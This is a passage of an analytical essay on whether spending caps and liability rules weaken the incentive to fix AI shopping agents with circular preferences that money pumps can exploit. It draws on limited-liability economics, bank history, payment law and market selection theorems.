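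An agent like this doesn't maximize expected utility, so the step from "can't be pumped" to "coherent" fails. Bales mentions possible repairs, such as assuming continuity for simplicity or using a weaker theory without it. He is less doubtful than Thornley about money pumps against agents with gaps in their preferences, and suspects that such a pump works for predicting behaviour.

The distinction matters less to a provider. A seller of worthless guarantees against tiny risks could take up to B from such an agent, and those payments would count toward L just as swap fees do. The provider has a reason to stop these payments, but it could do so with a blunt rule such as "never buy a guarantee", which would leave the agent's preferences unchanged.

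### Weighing the cost of a fix

Bales's second argument weighs the benefits of full immunity to exploitation against its drawbacks. He accepts that human effort, competition and the use of AI in training will probably make AI systems less exploitable, but he doubts that these pressures will make them fully immune.

One of his reasons is that exploiters have other methods, such as lying or trading on better information, which can work even against a perfectly coherent agent. If the headphone seller can no longer charge for swaps, he may charge $150 for the $120 pair instead. The principal loses $30 either way, and Δ is zero. A cap makes such substitution more likely to cancel the benefit of fixing the agent's circular preferences, because all the seller's methods draw on the same budget. If overcharging alone would use up that budget, the principal loses the same amount with or without the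 fix.

Effort spent on coherence also isn't available for other improvements, such as Bales's example of teaching a system to reason better about finance. So N × s × Δ > C isn't enough by itself to justify that effort. If a provider's engineers can do only one project this year, and better fraud detection would save each user $50 for the same cost, they should do that before they fix a $20 pump.

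Bales adds that deciding by expected utility takes an unmanageable amount of computation when the system describes possible situations in fine detail. He treats this as a real drawback but not a decisive one, because coarser descriptions or approximations make the computation feasible. The drawback seems minor for the headphone shopper, since the agent could remove the circle in its preferences almost instantly by giving each of the three models a single score. It grows if the agent has to be consistent across everything it might ever buy.

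His last cost arises when an AI system designs its own successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to get A instead of C, which the original system considers a worse result, so the original has a reason not to make the change. This reason applies to agents that reform themselves, but not to a human developer who wants users to stop losing money and isn't attached to the original preferences.

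Company boards offer some evidence that exploitable decision-makers can survive. Three directors can each have transitive preferences and still produce a circle by majority vote, with two preferring X to Y, two preferring Y to Z and two preferring Z to X. Bales infers that either these circles do little harm in practice or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. He calls this part of his case "handwavey", and the example doesn't show whether Δ is small or C is large. But boards control far more money than a shopping agent under a $150 mandate. If their circles persist with that much money at stake, an agent's circles might persist with or without a cap.

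### How many exploiters there are

A common objection to this argument is that hardly anyone runs money pumps. In Bales's version, immunity to purely hypothetical exploitation has no benefit. The danger is real only if other parties know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and are able to. Harris says that a system that always avoids exploitation will spend a lot of resources on situations that are unlikely to arise.

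The formula can include this by adding q, the fraction of users whose agents meet a working pump:

N × q × s × Δ > C.

If there are a million users, each affected user loses $20 and the provider bears all the losses, then at q = 1/1,000 a complete fix is worth only $20,000 to the provider. The $500,000 fix is worthwhile only if q exceeds 2.5%, or 25% if the provider bears a tenth of the losses. At low values of q, the objection holds even without a cap. Caps strengthen it because they lower Δ and because fewer people may want to run a pump that can take only a few dollars.

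However, Bales notes that ordinary events can lead an agent through a bad sequence of choices even without an exploiter. For example, if two honest shops change their discounts every few days, an incoherent agent could keep buying, returning and rebuying headphones, paying the return postage each time. He argues that this supports immunity only to the sequences likely to occur naturally, whereas an adversary could look for any weakness. Accidental cycles also tend to be short because no one is trying to keep them going, so their losses will usually fall below the cap, where each improvement keeps its full value.

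An agent might also notice the pattern after a round or two and stop dealing with that seller. This limits what one seller can take, but a different seller can try the next week. If fifteen sellers each get one $2 fee, the full $30 headphone budget is still lost.

Bales leaves open whether AI systems exploiting one another would change the picture, for example because an adversary might gain access to a system's source code. Shopping agents may make exploitation easier even without that access, because anyone can sign up for a popular agent, offer it trades and see which ones it accepts. If a million users have the same model, a pump that works on the exploiter's own copy will probably work on many of theirs. So q could stay close to zero for years and then rise sharply once someone automates the method. If a provider's million users each have a $150 budget, they could lose up to $150 million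 in total, and the provider's own exposure is s times that amount.

Bales's final, weaker prediction is that exploitation pushes AI systems toward coherence mainly in the situations they're likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. He adds that developers currently shape a system in a training environment, so any coherence may be limited to similar environments. An agent that has trained and worked only under $150 mandates could become consistent about headphone swaps and still be vulnerable to Gustafsson's million-dollar pump, because no one would have lost money to that pump.

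## Limited liability and capped losses in theory and history

A provider's incentive to fix an exploitable agent depends on how much of the loss the provider bears. Economists have long studied decision-makers who keep the gains from a risk but bear only part of the losses, such as the shareholders of a company with limited liability. They usually find that such people take more risk and less care. A spending cap also limits losses, but whether it has the same effect depends on what happens to the part of the loss above the cap.

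### One gamble under two caps

A gamble with equal chances of winning $100 and losing $120 has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 120 = −$10, so someone who cares only about expected money declines it.

If the law limits that person's liability to $50, their expected value becomes 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = +$25, and they accept the gamble. If it fails, creditors or victims bear the remaining $70. That costs them $35 on average, so the gamble still loses $10 overall.

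A spending cap of $50 doesn't pass any of the loss to other people. If the gamble can be scaled down, the agent has to shrink the stake to 50/120 of the original, so it can win about $42 or lose $50, for an expected value of about −$4. If the gamble comes in only one size, the cap blocks it.

In general, for a gamble with outcome x, a liability cap of K gives the decision-maker

max(x, −K),

while a spending cap gives

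k × x, where k = min(1, K / largest possible loss).

A spending cap scales a gamble's possible gains and losses down by the same proportion, so a gamble that loses money on average still does. A liability cap can make such a gamble profitable on average for the party it protects, because it limits losses without reducing gains. This comparison assumes that the principal's own money is at stake and that nobody refunds it.

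### Why owners with limited liability like risk

Jensen and Meckling (1976) studied a firm that owes its lenders a fixed amount X*. If the firm turns out to be worth X, the lenders receive min(X, X*) and the owners keep the rest, max(X − X*, 0). The owners' share works like an option to buy the firm back from its lenders for X*. It becomes more valuable as the possible outcomes spread out, because the owners benefit when good outcomes get better and lose nothing more when bad ones get worse.

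For example, suppose a firm owes 100 and can choose one of two projects. Project 1 pays 110 for certain. Project 2 pays 160 or 40 with equal chance, an average of 100. With project 1 the lenders get 100 and the owners get 10. With project 2 the lenders get 70 on average and the owners get 30, so the owners prefer the project that is worth less in total. Jensen and Meckling express their gain as

S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂),

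where S is the value of the owners' claim, B the value of the lenders' claim and V the value of the whole firm. Here the owners gain 30 at the lenders' expense, minus the 10 by which the firm's value falls, which leaves 20. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own.

However, lenders who expect the owners to choose project 2 will lend only 70 in return for the promise of 100. The owners then end up with 70 + 30 = 100, which is 10 less than project 1 would have brought in, so the owners bear the loss. If the lenders could ensure project 1 by spending 4 on monitoring, they would lend 96, and the owners would have 106. Owners therefore have a reason to accept restrictions in loan contracts and to hire outside auditors. But Jensen and Meckling doubt that such restrictions can be complete, because lenders who wanted to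 cover every decision would almost have to manage the firm themselves. A principal who tried to write a mandate covering every possible bad purchase would have much the same problem.

Limited liability also affects firms that dislike risk. Gollier, Koehl and Rochet, in *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, consider a risk-averse firm that chooses how much to invest in a risky project. If it starts with wealth W and invests an amount a that earns a return r per dollar, it ends with

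max(0, W + a × r).

In one model of limited liability, the firm's best investment is always larger than it would be under full liability. Below a certain level of wealth, the firm "bets for resurrection" by investing as much as it can.

The first gamble shows how this can happen. Suppose a firm can take it at any size up to the original, and its utility is the square root of its final wealth. A firm with $100 gets a utility of 10 if it declines and 0.5 × √200, or about 7.1, from the full gamble, so it declines. A firm with $10 gets about 3.2 if it declines and 0.5 × √110, or about 5.2, from the full gamble. It has only $10 to lose, so it bets as much as it can. The firm switches from betting to declining at a wealth of about $33. More wealth makes this firm more careful, but Gollier, Koehl and Rochet find in *Risk-Taking Behaviour With Expected Utility and Limited Liability* that additional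 equity doesn't necessarily reduce a firm's preferred exposure to risk.

These decision-makers are all coherent. The firm that bets its last $10, for example, is maximizing expected utility. These models can therefore help us judge whether a cap makes an agent or its provider less careful, but not whether a cap preserves inconsistent preferences.

A spending cap could make an agent reckless if the agent's goal treats all failures alike. Suppose a principal needs a spare part worth $100 and the agent has $60 left. If developers trained the agent only to complete tasks, it would treat failing with $60 left as no better than failing with nothing, so it would pay $60 for a one-in-ten chance of getting the part. That chance is worth only $10, so the principal would lose $50 on average even though the agent stayed within the cap. This is an inference from the models of firms. Developers could avoid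 the problem by also rewarding the agent for money it doesn't spend.

### Care when someone else pays

A person is "judgment proof" if they can't pay all the damages they legally owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models how this affects the care that people take. Suppose someone takes care that costs c, which leaves a probability p(c) of an accident causing harm h. The efficient level of care minimizes the total cost,

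c + p(c) × h.

But someone with assets y, where y is less than h, can't pay more than y. If they are indifferent to risk and must pay for any accident they cause, they minimize

c + p(c) × y.

In Shavell's example, an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Suppose a precaution costs this person $2,000 worth of effort and cuts the chance of the accident from 10% to 5%. The precaution is worth taking because it saves $5,000 in expected harm, but the injurer skips it because it reduces their own expected payment by only $1,500. Shavell shows that people with few enough assets take no care, and that above that level care increases with assets. Limited assets can also lead people and firms into activities they should avoid. For example, a utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

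A negligence rule can restore some of this care because people who take the legally required care owe nothing. If the law requires the $2,000 precaution, taking it saves the injurer the whole expected payment of 10% × $30,000 = $3,000, so they take it. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later analysis of Shavell's model, finds the opposite when care requires spending money instead of effort, with injurers taking more care under strict liability than under negligence.

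Suppose instead that a spending cap limits the harm itself to $30,000. The precaution still costs $2,000 but now prevents only $1,500 of expected harm, so skipping it is efficient. The decision-maker skips it, as the judgment-proof injurer did, but nobody bears a further $70,000 loss. If a provider does less to prevent money pumps once caps are in place, the reason may be that there is less money to protect. The problem Shavell describes returns if the provider bears only part of the capped loss, because it will then skip some repairs that would save users more than they cost.

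Insurance doesn't necessarily solve this problem. If Shavell's injurer buys full coverage for the $100,000 accident, 70% of the premium pays for losses they wouldn't otherwise bear. Someone indifferent to risk therefore buys no coverage, and someone who dislikes risk buys it only if their assets are high enough. If insurers can observe how careful customers are, they can charge careful ones less, and fully insured customers then take the efficient level of care. Otherwise, customers buy only partial coverage, which leaves them with some of the loss and a reason to be careful, much as a deductible does.

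Compulsory insurance can even make people less careful. Shavell shows that people with compulsory full coverage take no care if insurers can't observe what they do. The later *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) again finds that insurance requirements tend to improve care when insurers can observe it and weaken it when they can't. An insurer of shopping agents might therefore want to test how an agent responds to circular offers before setting a premium. If it charged every provider the same amount, providers would have less reason to fix their agents.

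### Bank owners who had more to lose

From 1817 until 1933, shareholders in most US banks had "double liability". If the bank failed, someone with a $100 share could lose the share and owe up to another $100. Some states instead gave shareholders ordinary limited liability. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) uses this difference to compare around 4,200 state-regulated banks of similar size during the Great Depression.

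The study matched six states with limited liability, including Missouri and New Jersey, to six neighbors with double liability. Each comparison stayed within one Federal Reserve district because the districts' policies differed. The study also used nationally regulated banks, whose shareholders had double liability everywhere, to check whether local economic shocks explained the results. It counted a bank as distressed if the bank closed, even temporarily, was acquired by another bank, or had to issue new shares to replenish its capital.

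Banks with limited liability had a 29% higher rate of distress, and were 69% more likely to be acquired and 20% more likely to close permanently. Shareholders paid the extra penalty only after a bank had failed, so the money couldn't have kept the bank open. This is good evidence that liability changed how people behaved before the failure.

It is less clear what the limited-liability banks did differently. In 1928, they had neither more debt nor less cash than the others. They might have made riskier loans, or gambled more after their first losses. Depositors might also have been quicker to withdraw money from banks they thought were risky.

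Earlier research is mixed, as Aldunate and colleagues acknowledge. Grossman, using state-level data from 1892 to 1930, found more failures under limited liability in normal times but fewer in banking crises. Mitchener found no statistically significant relationship in county-level data from 1929 to 1933. One possible reason is that depositors watch a bank less closely when they can rely on the shareholders' extra payment. The 2021 study probably deserves more weight because it uses data on individual banks and matches them more carefully, but it doesn't settle the matter.

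*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) also links limited liability to greater risk-taking. It studies bank managers in New England, where marital property laws limited liability for newly married bankers. Banks whose managers had married after such a law had more debt, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and were slower to recognize losses. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest where the managers' liability had fallen the most.

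These results probably depend on whether the people who made the decisions also had to pay. Aldunate (2021), in a summary of *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, suggests that double liability worked mainly because bank managers and directors owned many of the shares. An AI model has no savings to lose, so the nearest equivalent to these bankers is the company that trains and sells the agent. Making the user pay for the agent's mistakes would affect that company only indirectly.

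Deposit insurance protects the people whose money is at risk, much as refunds protect a shopper. In *Stealing Deposits*, Calomiris and Jaremski (2019) studied several US states that adopted it before the federal system existed. The laws covered only some banks within each state. According to their 2016 draft, the laws also took effect at different times, which helps separate the effect of insurance from other changes.

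Insured banks took on more risk during the First World War, when crop prices were rising, and competed aggressively for the deposits of uninsured banks nearby. *Stealing Deposits*, a Cato Institute research brief based on the study, reports that deposits flowed most strongly to insured banks in the counties where price rises had the biggest effect. The banks mostly used this money to make new loans. When prices fell after the war, the insured systems collapsed with especially high losses.

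Calomiris and Jaremski attribute this to deposit insurance, which removed the discipline that cautious depositors had imposed. If banks or merchants refund every bad purchase an agent makes, users may similarly stop caring which agent wastes less money. A careless provider could then attract as many customers as a careful one. The analogy is limited because a shopping agent with a fixed budget can't expand its risks the way a bank can by attracting more deposits.

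### Who pays when an agent buys badly

US rules differ for bank accounts, credit cards and business payments, and their limits on consumer losses apply mainly to unauthorized payments. *The Next AI Frontier*, an October 2025 analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, gives typical limits of $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, provided the consumer gives adequate notice. Many card issuers protect customers further. The issuer generally pays first, but it can use a chargeback to pass the loss to the merchant's bank and ultimately to the merchant. The merchant can defeat the chargeback with enough evidence that the customer authorized the payment.

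A signed mandate could provide evidence that the user authorized a purchase. It would then both limit how much the agent can spend and make it harder for the user to recover what it did spend. But Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues point out in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that courts and regulators have yet to test this kind of evidence.

Lawyers also disagree about what happens when an agent ignores its instructions. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, another law firm's analysis, the law on disputes between users and their banks is largely settled. Under Regulation E, which covers electronic payments from consumer accounts, a consumer who gives an agent their credentials is presumed to have authorized its payments, even those outside the instructions. Klungness and colleagues say it is unresolved whether giving an agent access counts as authorization, and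 that the regulation leaves open what happens if the agent violates its instructions. If Goodwin is right, the user bears the loss unless they can recover it from someone other than the bank.

Under Regulation Z, consumers who pay by credit card can dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, and Goodwin expects merchants to bear most of those losses. Businesses have less protection for payments governed by Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code. If a business and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, the business generally must honor the payment even if nobody authorized it.

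Many disputes will fall between a clear error and a clear success. *When AI Clicks "Pay"* (Earp-Thomas, 2026) describes an agent that misunderstands what a user wants and buys a more expensive product. The user may consider the charge unauthorized, while the bank and the merchant consider it valid. Goodwin's example is a flight that meets every instruction but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition.

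The headphone shopper's fees would be even harder to dispute, because the user authorized payments within a budget, the agent agreed to each swap, and the seller delivered what the agent chose. None of the legal analyses considers circular trades, but under the rules as they describe them, the user would probably bear the loss. If the user did win a chargeback, the seller would have to return the fee and gain nothing from the pump. Merchant liability could therefore discourage exploiters even if the agent's provider paid nothing.

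The provider's own liability is the least settled. Goodwin says that disputes between users and providers will depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Contracts may also matter. Large merchants can use them to shift the risk of authorization disputes to the provider, but small ones often lack the bargaining power. A provider may therefore bear a substantial share of the losses from purchases at a large retailer but almost none at a small shop.

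Shavell suggests extending liability to parties who have assets and can control the person causing harm. An agent's provider fits that description, since it can change how the agent chooses, which a user or card issuer usually can't. Card networks already regulate providers to some extent. Goodwin reports that Visa requires them to register, verify users' instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions and keep records. Those requirements wouldn't catch the headphone-shopping agent, because it stays within its budget.

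Even without legal liability, a provider whose agent wastes money can lose customers or have to lower its price. If users know that an agent will waste $12 a year, they should be willing to pay $12 less for it, as Jensen and Meckling's lenders pay less for a risky promise. The provider then bears the whole loss through its price. But this works only if users can estimate the loss, which is hard when it consists of six $2 fees spread over a year of purchases and each fee has a receipt for something the agent agreed to buy.

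## Market selection theorems and traders whose losses are bounded

Even if a provider never fixes an agent that wastes money, users can switch to a rival whose agent wastes less. Economists have long argued that firms and traders that choose badly lose money and disappear, so the survivors behave as if they were rational, whatever their actual reasons. This is the market selection hypothesis, and economists have spent decades working out when it holds. It closely resembles the claim that competition will weed out incoherent agents.

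*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) traces the market selection hypothesis to Alchian and Friedman. Alchian wrote in 1950 that "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear." Friedman argued in 1953 that such natural selection helps to justify the assumption that firms maximize profits. Alchian made the weaker claim that a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone in it is loafing. Selection also can't favor behavior that nobody exhibits. If every shopping agent on the market had circular preferences, competition would favor the one that lost least, even though its preferences were circular too.

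Losses can drive a firm out of the market in two ways. A firm that pays its costs from past earnings eventually runs out of money, and a firm that relies on investors closes when they stop funding it. A transacting agent spends its principal's money and has no savings of its own, so it is more like the firm with investors and disappears when principals stop giving it budgets.

### Consistent traders can lose

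Early mathematical results showed that markets don't reward consistency as such. Suppose a trader can repeatedly bet any share of her money at even odds on an event that has a 60% chance. If she maximizes expected money, she stakes everything each time, because each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average. Her chance of having any money left after ten rounds is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Another trader always stakes a fifth of his money, though he can't explain why. He gains or loses 20% each round, and over many rounds his money grows by about 2% a round.

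The second trader happens to follow the Kelly rule, which maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth. The first trader is coherent, but she will almost certainly go broke.

In a real market the odds aren't fixed, because they depend on how everyone else bets. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that even then, a trader whose rule always gives the highest expected growth in their share of total wealth eventually owns everything. They also found that traders with rational rules can lose out to traders with irrational ones. According to Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000), the same work also shows that the most accurate forecasters don't necessarily come out ahead if all traders save at the same rate and none of them maximizes the expected logarithm of next period's outcome.

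Firms have a similar problem. Dutta and Radner found in 1999 that a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends limits its reserves, so a long enough run of losses can bankrupt it. Firms that want to last have to follow a different rule.

### The survival index

Later theorems let traders choose how much to save, and the results were more favorable to Alchian and Friedman. Sandroni found that if traders are equally patient and some know the true probabilities of future events, only traders with correct expectations survive in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this result to a wide class of economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event.

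Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, give a simple version. In each period one of several states occurs, such as rain or sunshine, always with the same true probabilities ρ. For each state, traders can buy a security that pays only if that state occurs. The economy's total income stays between fixed limits. Every trader dislikes risk, will pay almost anything to avoid consuming nothing, and gives every state that can occur some chance of occurring. Trader i believes the probabilities are ρᵢ and has a discount factor βᵢ, which is the weight they put on next period's utility relative to this period's. The trader's survival index is

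sᵢ = log βᵢ − Σ ρ(s) × log(ρ(s)/ρᵢ(s)),

where the sum runs over the possible states s. The sum is the relative entropy of the trader's beliefs from the truth. It is zero if the beliefs are correct and grows as they get worse. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, which means that their consumption falls toward zero with probability one. Attitudes to risk make no difference as long as they meet the assumptions.

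For example, suppose rain and sunshine are equally likely. One trader knows this, and the other thinks the chance of rain is 0.6. The second trader's relative entropy is

0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020.

If both traders have log utility and are equally patient, each divides their investment between the two securities in proportion to their beliefs. Each rainy day multiplies the mistaken trader's wealth relative to the other's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each sunny day multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One day of each multiplies it by 0.96, so it typically halves about every 34 days and is down to about a thousandth of its starting value after 340.

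Smaller errors reduce a trader's relative wealth much more slowly. A trader who believes the chance of rain is 0.55 has a relative entropy of about 0.005, so their relative wealth takes about 138 periods to halve. With an error half as large, selection is only a quarter as fast.

Greater patience can make up for a mistaken belief. If the accurate trader has a discount factor of 0.96 and the trader who believes 0.6 has one of 0.98, the mistaken trader has a slightly higher index. In the long run, the accurate trader vanishes and prices reflect the wrong belief.

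When every trader is wrong, the least wrong trader does best. This result is the mathematical counterpart of Alchian's race. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online economics lecture from QuantEcon, simulates 10,000 histories in which the truth is an even mixture of two traders' beliefs. The first trader's beliefs are closer to the truth, with a relative entropy of 0.073 compared with 0.281 for the second. Each trader starts with half of the total consumption, and after 100 periods the first has 92% on average.

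### Traders who can't stake their future income

In these theorems, a mistaken trader can lose everything because they can bet all their wealth, including income they haven't yet received. Someone who is sure it will rain can sell claims on decades of future wages and bet the money on rain. A limit on such bets can keep this trader in the market.

Cao (2014), in *Speculation and Financial Wealth Distribution under Belief Heterogeneity*, lets traders borrow only against an asset they own. If a bet fails, they can default and lose the asset but keep their present and future income. Cao proves that if consuming nothing is infinitely bad, as with log utility, every trader's consumption stays above some positive level, however wrong the trader's beliefs are. A trader who loses every asset can bet again with next period's income.

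Surviving in this sense doesn't have to mean living well. For log utility, if a trader's income is never below e and total resources are never above 1, Cao's proof gives a minimum consumption c of

log c = log e / (1 − β).

With e = 0.4 and β = 0.96, c is about one ten-billionth. The guarantee is so weak because an optimistic trader may keep postponing consumption to buy more of the asset.

But a ban on borrowing against an asset can make mistaken traders richer in the long run. In Cao's numerical example, some traders are too optimistic about the asset and the others have correct beliefs. If nobody can borrow, the optimists consume less, buy more and more of the asset and push up its price, so their wealth grows. If they can borrow against the asset, they end up with little financial wealth.

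Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov (2013), in *Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, find a similar reversal when people can trade only a risk-free bond. One type of trader knows how incomes change over time, and the other has to learn it. The learner loses wealth to the expert when markets are complete, but when only the bond is available, both survive, the learner gains wealth, and the expert ends up at his debt limit.

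Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) simulate this in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*. Two traders share a total income of 1. In each period one receives two thirds and the other one third, with equal chances. The first trader knows the chances, but the second believes he has a 55% chance of receiving the smaller share. With complete markets, his average consumption falls from 0.493 to 0.432 over 100 periods, and he builds up a debt of about three years' average income. When the traders can trade only a bond, his pessimism makes him save as a precaution, and his consumption rises from 0.492 to 0.526. He is still slightly worse off than he would be with correct beliefs, because he puts off too much consumption.

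Limits on debt also protect him when he can bet on every state. Blume and colleagues ran this version for 11,000 periods and averaged the results over the last 10,000. His consumption averaged 0.284 with a debt limit of 16 years' average income, and 0.483, close to an equal share, with a limit of two years' income. They distinguish this limit from a tax on trades, which slows losses but doesn't guarantee that the trader survives. Similarly, a payment rule that delays each purchase slows a money pump, while a total budget limits how much it can take.

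The losing trader in this model never changes his mind. He attributes his losses to bad luck and expects to own everything in the end. This illustrates why losses alone may not lead an agent to correct itself, but it isn't evidence about how real traders respond, because Blume and colleagues assume that traders don't learn. The headphone shopper would likewise see nothing wrong with its last swap, because it preferred what it got.

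Blume and colleagues also calculate that a debt limit of 36% of a year's income gives the best result for the worse-off trader when nobody knows whose beliefs are right. Traders who agreed on the probabilities would borrow 33% to even out their incomes, so this limit leaves room for useful trades but little for bets. The equivalent for a shopping agent would be a budget slightly above the price of what it has to buy.

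### A budget renewed each month

A shopping agent whose principal renews its budget every month is in a similar position to Cao's traders, since it can waste this month's money but can't spend next month's.

Suppose a trader and a shopping agent each start with $150 and waste 8% of what they have every month. The trader has no other income, so after a year it has about $55 left (150 × 0.92¹²). The agent receives a new $150 each month and spends $138 of it usefully. Over a year it makes $1,656 of useful purchases, compared with $1,800 for an agent that wastes nothing, and this 8% gap stays the same however long it runs.

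Renewal therefore stops the agent's losses from compounding, which is what drives traders out of the market in the theorems. The principal still loses the same $144 a year.

The comparison with Cao's model is an inference, and it has an important limit. Cao's traders receive their next income whatever they did with the last one, but a principal can look at the receipts and give next month's $150 to a different agent. A wasteful agent's survival therefore depends on whether its principal notices the waste and cares enough to switch.

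### Mistakes that survive without a cap

Traders with wrong beliefs can also survive in complete markets with no limit on losses. Cao cites two studies in which traders' preferences make this possible: *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan and co-authors, 2006) and a study by Borovička.

QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains Borovička's model, which uses recursive preferences. These separate how much people dislike risk from how willing they are to move consumption from one year to another, whereas in the standard theory one number determines both. An optimistic trader holds more of the risky asset, which pays a higher return on average, and she may save more because she expects that return to be even higher. But her large positions also make her wealth more volatile, which slows its long-run growth. In the standard theory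 the net result of these effects is always that the more accurate trader wins, but with recursive preferences it may not be.

In an example worked out from QuantEcon's formulas, one trader has correct beliefs and the other overestimates the economy's growth rate by d. Both have γ = 2 and ψ = 2/3, where γ measures how much they dislike risk and 1/ψ how readily they move consumption between years. If the volatility of growth is σ, the optimist drives out the accurate trader in the long run when d is less than 2σ². If d is larger, both survive. With volatility of 2% a year, the threshold is 0.08 percentage points.

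To find out whether spending caps keep mistaken traders in a market, one would therefore have to compare similar traders with and without caps.

### From wrong beliefs to circular preferences

These theorems support the argument about incoherent agents less than they seem to. The traders who vanish in Sandroni's work and in Blume and Easley's all maximize expected utility. They have consistent preferences and mistaken beliefs, so the market selects among coherent agents. The work on betting rules does include incoherent traders, some of whom win.

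Economists can sometimes apply the theory without knowing a trader's true beliefs. In *Survival in Speculative Markets*, Dindo (2019) calculates "effective" beliefs from how traders divide their consumption between states, and effective discount factors from how they divide it over time. Survival depends on these effective beliefs and discount factors, which suggests that market selection depends on how traders spend, whether or not their preferences are consistent.

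The theorems don't cover an agent with circular preferences, but its losses are easy to calculate. Suppose two traders each have $10,000 that earns 0.5% a month. Both have accurate beliefs, but one has circular preferences and loses 2% of its wealth to a money pump every month. Its wealth relative to the other's halves in about 34 months, as it did for the trader who thought the chance of rain was 0.6.

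Suppose a rule caps the fees at $4 a month. At a return of 0.5% a month, paying $4 every month forever is worth 4/0.005 = $800 today, so the trader with circular preferences is in the same position as someone who started with $9,200 and paid no fees. Its wealth settles at 92% of its rival's, whereas without the cap it would certainly go extinct.

Whether the cap protects a trader depends on its size relative to the trader's wealth. The same $4 cap that protects the larger trader only delays the ruin of one that starts with $600. This smaller trader earns $3 in the first month and pays $4, then loses slightly more each month until its capital falls to $200. Below that, 2% of its wealth is less than $4, so the cap no longer limits the fee, and the trader loses about 1.5% of its remaining wealth each month, just as it would without a cap.

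### When several sellers run the pump

So far, the agent has dealt with only one seller. Competition between sellers might protect the agent, because a rival can offer the same swap for less. The calculation below is new and assumes that every seller knows the agent's preferences.

Suppose each headphone swap costs a seller $0.50 in handling, and the agent will pay up to $2. A single seller charges $2 and makes $1.50 per swap. If several sellers compete, they have a reason to undercut each other until the fee falls to $0.50 and nobody makes a profit. If the mandate allows ten swaps, competition cuts the principal's loss from $20 to $5.

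The sellers could also compete for the first sale. If $120 just covers the cost of the headphones and a buyer will later bring in $15 of profit on ten swaps, competing sellers will cut the price to $105. The principal then pays $105 plus $20 in fees, or $125 in total. The loss is again $5, the cost of carrying out ten pointless swaps.

If the agent has $30 for fees and no limit on the number of swaps, competition doesn't help the principal. A single seller takes the $30 in 15 swaps at $2, and competing sellers take it in 60 swaps at $0.50. With competing sellers, the money covers handling costs instead of profit, but the principal loses all of it either way. Competition protects this agent only if something else limits how many times it trades, such as a maximum number of payments or a short expiry time.

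An allowlist can weaken the protection that competition provides. A mandate that names a single merchant excludes strangers, but it also excludes anyone who would offer the swap for less. Naming three or four trusted merchants would preserve some competition but would also give the agent more merchants with whom it could trade in circles.

Competition may also reduce the number of people who try to run money pumps on agents. Discovering which trades an agent will accept takes time and money. If rivals can immediately copy the method and push the fee down to cost, the person who discovered it can't recover what they spent. Pumps would then be most common where a seller can keep the method secret or has a captive customer.

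### How users and developers select models

In the theorems, a trader's wealth determines its influence. An AI model doesn't gain or lose wealth. Its use grows when people adopt it and shrinks when they leave or its developer withdraws it.

The mathematics is still similar. In Blume and Easley's example with log utility, the price of a security is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. After each period, a trader's share of total wealth is multiplied by the probability they gave to what happened, divided by that average. Traders who did better than average gain and the rest lose. The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types spread through a population, has the same structure. For models competing for users, one version is

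dxᵢ/dt = λ × xᵢ × (uᵢ − ū).

Here xᵢ is the share of users who have model i, uᵢ is what the model is worth to a user each month, and ū is the average of this value across all users. The number λ measures how strongly users respond to differences. If model i produces benefits worth Vᵢ a month and would lose Lᵢ a month to pumps without a cap, then under a monthly cap of B,

uᵢ = Vᵢ − min(Lᵢ, B).

In this example, two equally useful models each start with half the users. The coherent one loses nothing to money pumps, and the incoherent one would lose $120 a month. With λ at 0.002, a $100 difference in monthly value shrinks the worse model's share relative to the better one's by about 18% a month. Both this λ and the caps in the table are only illustrative.

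| Monthly cap on losses | Difference in monthly losses | Incoherent model's share after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | 5% |
| $30 | $30 | 33% |
| $4 | $4 | 48% |

The cap never increases the difference, and any cap above zero leaves the coherent model with some advantage. But under a $4 cap, that advantage is so small that the incoherent model still has nearly half of the users after a year, and developers may well have replaced both models by then. The difference disappears only between two models that would both lose at least the capped amount.

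Other differences between models can easily outweigh a small advantage from coherence. Suppose the incoherent model finds better bargains, worth an extra $10 a month to each user. Without a cap, it is $110 a month worse than its rival, and users abandon it. With a $30 cap it is $20 worse. With a $4 cap it is $6 better, so it spreads, and the cap has reversed selection toward coherence rather than only slowing it.

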